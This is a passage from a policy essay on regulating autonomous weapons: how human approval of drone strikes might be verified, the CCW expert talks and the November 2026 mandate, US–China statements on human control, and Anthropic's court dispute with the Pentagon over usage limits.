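| A person approves every attack | High where radio links fail | Blurred by homing missiles and ship defences | Hardly | Nearly every army |

The limit on robot vessels has a good precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, and both navies maintained the agreement for the rest of the Cold War. Requiring approval for every attack looks more like the submarine rule. A drone that needs approval over a jammed radio link loses much of its usefulness by complying, as a submarine did by surfacing.

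Scharre and Lamberth cite research by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons tend to be harder to regulate once armies have deployed them widely. That supports setting limits early, although the clearest evidence about what a weapon can do comes only after armies start using it.

### The same drone with and without a person

Inspectors checking a naval treaty could count battleships, but opening up a drone may not show whether it needs human approval to attack. The inspector will find a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge, but a single software setting can determine whether the drone sends its operator a picture and waits for approval or attacks by itself.

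A treaty that banned the hardware needed for autonomy would also ban the homing drones that nearly everyone would allow, because they need much the same hardware to follow a vehicle that a person has marked. Inspecting the software would not work much better, because an army can install a new version minutes after the inspector leaves. Drone makers already send frequent updates to the front.

Armies also have a good reason to keep the software secret. An enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the openness that would reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses. According to a United Nations machine transcript, Türkiye stated for the record at the Geneva talks in September 2026 that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

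An attack can provide some evidence of whether humans approved each strike. If 1,000 drones hit 1,000 different vehicles within ten seconds and the army has only 50 operators, each operator would have had to approve 20 attacks in that time. That looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove a violation, because the operators could have marked the vehicles over the previous hour and told the drones to wait.

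A treaty needs more checking when countries could gain more by cheating. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors and has not needed any, because a country would gain little by secretly building such lasers. But in a war with heavy jamming, a country could gain a great deal by secretly letting its drones attack without human approval.

### A record for every attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this problem in a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They did not try to prove that a weapon was incapable of acting alone. They wanted an army to be able to prove, after an attack, that a person had authorised it. In outline, the scheme works like this:

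1. An operator looks at the target and orders the attack.
2. The control station saves a record of what the operator saw and did, when it happened, and who was responsible.
3. Software turns the record into a short code called a hash. The same record always produces the same code, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record.
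4. The army keeps the record secret but deposits the code somewhere it cannot alter or withdraw it.
5. If inspectors later question the attack, the army shows them the record. They compute the code again and compare it with the one on deposit.

A modern hash has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different codes, so an army that forged a record afterwards would have no realistic chance of making it match. This prevents a government from inventing a human decision after an attack becomes embarrassing. The scheme also protects military secrets, since inspectors see only the records they ask for.

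Checking a sample could be enough to deter cheating. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks and nobody authorises 100 of them. If inspectors pick 300 attacks at random, the chance that they include at least one of the 100 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But this requires a list of attacks that does not come from the army under inspection, because that army would leave out the ones it wanted to hide. Inspectors would have to build the list from wreckage, satellite images and victims' reports. On a front where both sides launch thousands of similar drones a day, inspectors often could not tell who had launched a particular one.

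The record also does not prove that the operator thought about the target, since an officer can look at a picture for ten minutes and still approve whatever the software proposes. But the record would show how long the picture was on the screen, which is the kind of evidence missing from the dispute over Israel's Lavender.

A dishonest army could create false records at the time of the attack instead of forging them later. A program could approve every target while the control station saved a video of an operator who was not there. This would have been difficult in 2013, but AI can now generate such a video easily. The hash would still match, because it shows only whether the record has changed since it was deposited.

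Newer proposals would check the software itself. *AI Verification*, Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 report for a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests limiting inspections to the parts of a weapon that a treaty restricts, so that the owner could keep the rest secret. A tamper-resistant chip could report a hash of the program running on those parts, and inspectors could see whether the program had changed. The owner might still evade this check by adding a second computer, or by hiding an autonomous mode in the program before the first inspection.

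None of these methods can guarantee what an army will do on the first day of a major war, when one software update could remove the requirement for human approval across its whole force. They are more useful to governments that want to prove their restraint to each other, or to courts and parliaments that want to know what their country's army has done.

### Talks by consensus, votes by majority

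CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 it adopted conclusions, also nonbinding, that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, and should not deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law.

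Later that year, CCW members told the experts to draft, by consensus, "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met formally for 30 days over three years.

Governments that wanted to move faster also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The committee had passed similar resolutions by 164 to 5 in 2023 and 161 to 3 in 2024. The United States voted for both of those but against the 2025 resolution.

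The resolutions won these large majorities because they asked for little. The 2025 text urged CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", but it did not start negotiations or order more consultations in New York. Support for a treaty is broad but smaller. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Just over 70, including 66 of the 128 CCW members, were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

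### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their text on Friday, 4 September, though the meeting did not end until the early hours of the next morning. In den Bosch summarised it a few days later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript. The text has five main parts:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons, based on what a system is capable of doing
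- a statement that the law of war applies to them, with prohibitions and rules that follow from it
- a requirement for "control and human judgment", with an explanation of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand how it may be used and what effects to expect
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Both sides welcomed parts of this. The American delegate said that agreement on a description had "long eluded us". France pointed out that the text confirmed the division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate.

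The text was weaker than the draft the chair circulated in July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised that draft for requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and had urged governments to keep the detailed guidance on human control. On the last day, US and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) singles out one of these, a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets.

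| Safeguard | Before the last day | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must work predictably and reliably | Included | Removed |
| People review AI-selected targets before a strike | Included | Removed |
| Users consider ethics | Included | Removed |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Dropped by July | Absent |
| No weapons that target people | Absent | Absent |

The final changes came in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. Tan (2026) summarises the investigation for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years. But every delegation, including Austria's, joined the consensus.

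The loss of target review matters most for the dispute about human control. Italy said the adopted text allows people to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets an area and a type of target could claim to have exercised indirect control, so the text does not require a person to approve each attack. Türkiye put this interpretation on record, saying the text did not require constant direct human control.

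*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes objections to a clause in the December 2025 draft that let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The drafters had borrowed the clause from the treaty on cluster munitions, but critics noted that the draft left out that treaty's duty to report such stocks. The omission would make it harder to tell a small training stock from a secret arsenal.

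### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts' report left the next step to the CCW review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that an Irish-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year. At the conference, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium and New Zealand together pressed for a binding treaty within one year.

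Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference. A clear majority then supported a slower plan, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to that plan. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

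| Time | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

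Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" until both were removed from the text. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had also worked to weaken the text during the week. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

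Under the mandate the conference adopted, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

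The word "elaborate" is less of an obstacle to a treaty than the night's argument suggests. In a Russian-sponsored resolution in 2019, the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. The word "instrument" doesn't rule out a treaty either. States negotiated the CCW's 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions under a mandate for an "instrument" of unspecified legal status.

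The bigger obstacle is the consensus rule. The cybercrime committee could vote if its members failed to agree, but the CCW experts cannot. Russia or the United States can object to any paragraph, to the finished text, and to making it binding. The mandate still improves on the last one, because its goal is the instrument itself and not just its elements, but it gives reluctant governments no new reason to agree.

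### Why governments disagreed about the next step

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated that existing law was enough, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States said the experts needed more time to explain how existing rules apply, for example when a change to a weapon requires a new legal review. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each government does. India wanted enough time for orderly discussion and warned against stigmatising technologies that also have peaceful uses.

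The American argument has some merit. A treaty whose terms nobody has defined can end up like the submarine rule, which was clear on paper but useless in combat. Weak verification also gives cautious governments a reason to hesitate, since a binding rule would restrain countries that follow legal advice more than countries that don't.

Supporters of a treaty replied that discussion had gone as far as it could. Austria said another mandate to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes, and that if they stayed unsettled, countries would develop their own interpretations of the law. South Africa said going backwards after more than a decade would be hard to justify. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

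The case for agreeing limits quickly is strong if Watts is right about widely deployed weapons. In 2014 a ban would have required most armies to give up very little. By the end of 2028 the talks will be in their fifteenth year, and armies may have rebuilt their tactics around weapons that can attack without a link to an operator. Some questions need expert work, but governments can do that work during negotiations, so it is not a reason to leave the word "prohibitions" out of the mandate.

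### Ways round the veto

Campaigners see a way to start negotiations within the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol. If a majority of members agrees, currently at least 65, the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to every country. By the campaign's August count, 66 members were ready to negotiate, so the plan could fail if two of them changed their minds. That count was of members ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, though, and some others might also agree to a conference. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route.

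Opponents might be able to veto a protocol at a conference too. Under Article 8, states adopt additional protocols "in the same manner" as the convention itself, and the original conference decided by consensus. Opponents could attend and insist on the same procedure.

Other arms treaties have come from outside a blocked forum.

| Treaty | How supporters got round the obstacle | What happened next |
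|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Canada led separate negotiations | Most countries joined, but not the United States, Russia or China |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway led separate negotiations | More than 100 countries joined, again without those three |
| Arms trade, 2013 | The General Assembly voted after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | More than 100 countries joined, including China in 2020 |

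A treaty of this kind can change the behaviour of countries that don't join. The United States stayed outside the mine treaty but stopped using anti-personnel mines almost everywhere for many years. But between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Countries find it hard to keep to a limit that a dangerous neighbour ignores, which fits what Scharre and Lamberth found about fear of retaliation.

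Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise from outside than mines. Anyone can recognise a mine, and a victim's injuries show what caused them, but an army that uses an autonomous drone can claim a person was flying it. A separate treaty would still bind its members and could settle definitions that other governments might adopt later.

Some supporters of binding rules want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa warned in September that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major military powers involved. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes Løvold's opposing view that the draft deal would "keep talks trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process". A treaty without Russia and the United States would cover few of the weapons now in use, but waiting for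 them gains nothing if they never accept one.

Weapons that target people may be the most promising subject for a separate treaty, because a ban on them would draw a fairly clear line and has a precedent in the mine treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit these weapons, along with systems whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control. The experts' text did not include such a ban, so a separate negotiation would also take up a prohibition that the CCW has so far declined to adopt.

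### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have made narrower commitments without a treaty. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections or penalties. It still fits Scharre and Lamberth's criteria quite well, because it draws a clear line, involves few countries and covers a power that neither leader had much reason to give to a machine. For the same reasons, it may not have changed what either country would do.

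Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that in China's account AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

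Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is so vague that it could describe both a commander who launches a munition to search for tanks and an officer who glances at a list. Without a written text, neither government can accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents may be more useful in practice. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries would set one up. If their robot boats fired on each other by mistake, officers could use it to explain what had happened. The call would probably come too late to stop the first exchange of fire, but it might keep the two governments from ordering a second.

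### Limits set by a supplier

A company can limit what an army does with its software, at least while the army accepts the limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not reject such weapons in principle, so better models could remove his objection.

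The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose American systems to sabotage. The company challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company sought a new hearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis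 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority's reasoning makes such limits difficult to enforce. A supplier must keep some influence over how the model behaves to hold an army to its terms, and the court allowed the government to treat that influence as a danger. The government's concern has some basis, because a commander needs to know that software will work in battle, and voters have not chosen a company to decide how their country fights. But the same objection would apply to a company that pressed the government to use its weapons more freely.

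Even a supplier that wins in court can restrict only its own products, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download. A drone can also pick out a tank without a large language model, using a much smaller program that runs on a cheap chip. Anthropic's condition did not cover software that finds targets for people to approve, such as Maven, in which Claude was embedded during the war with Iran.
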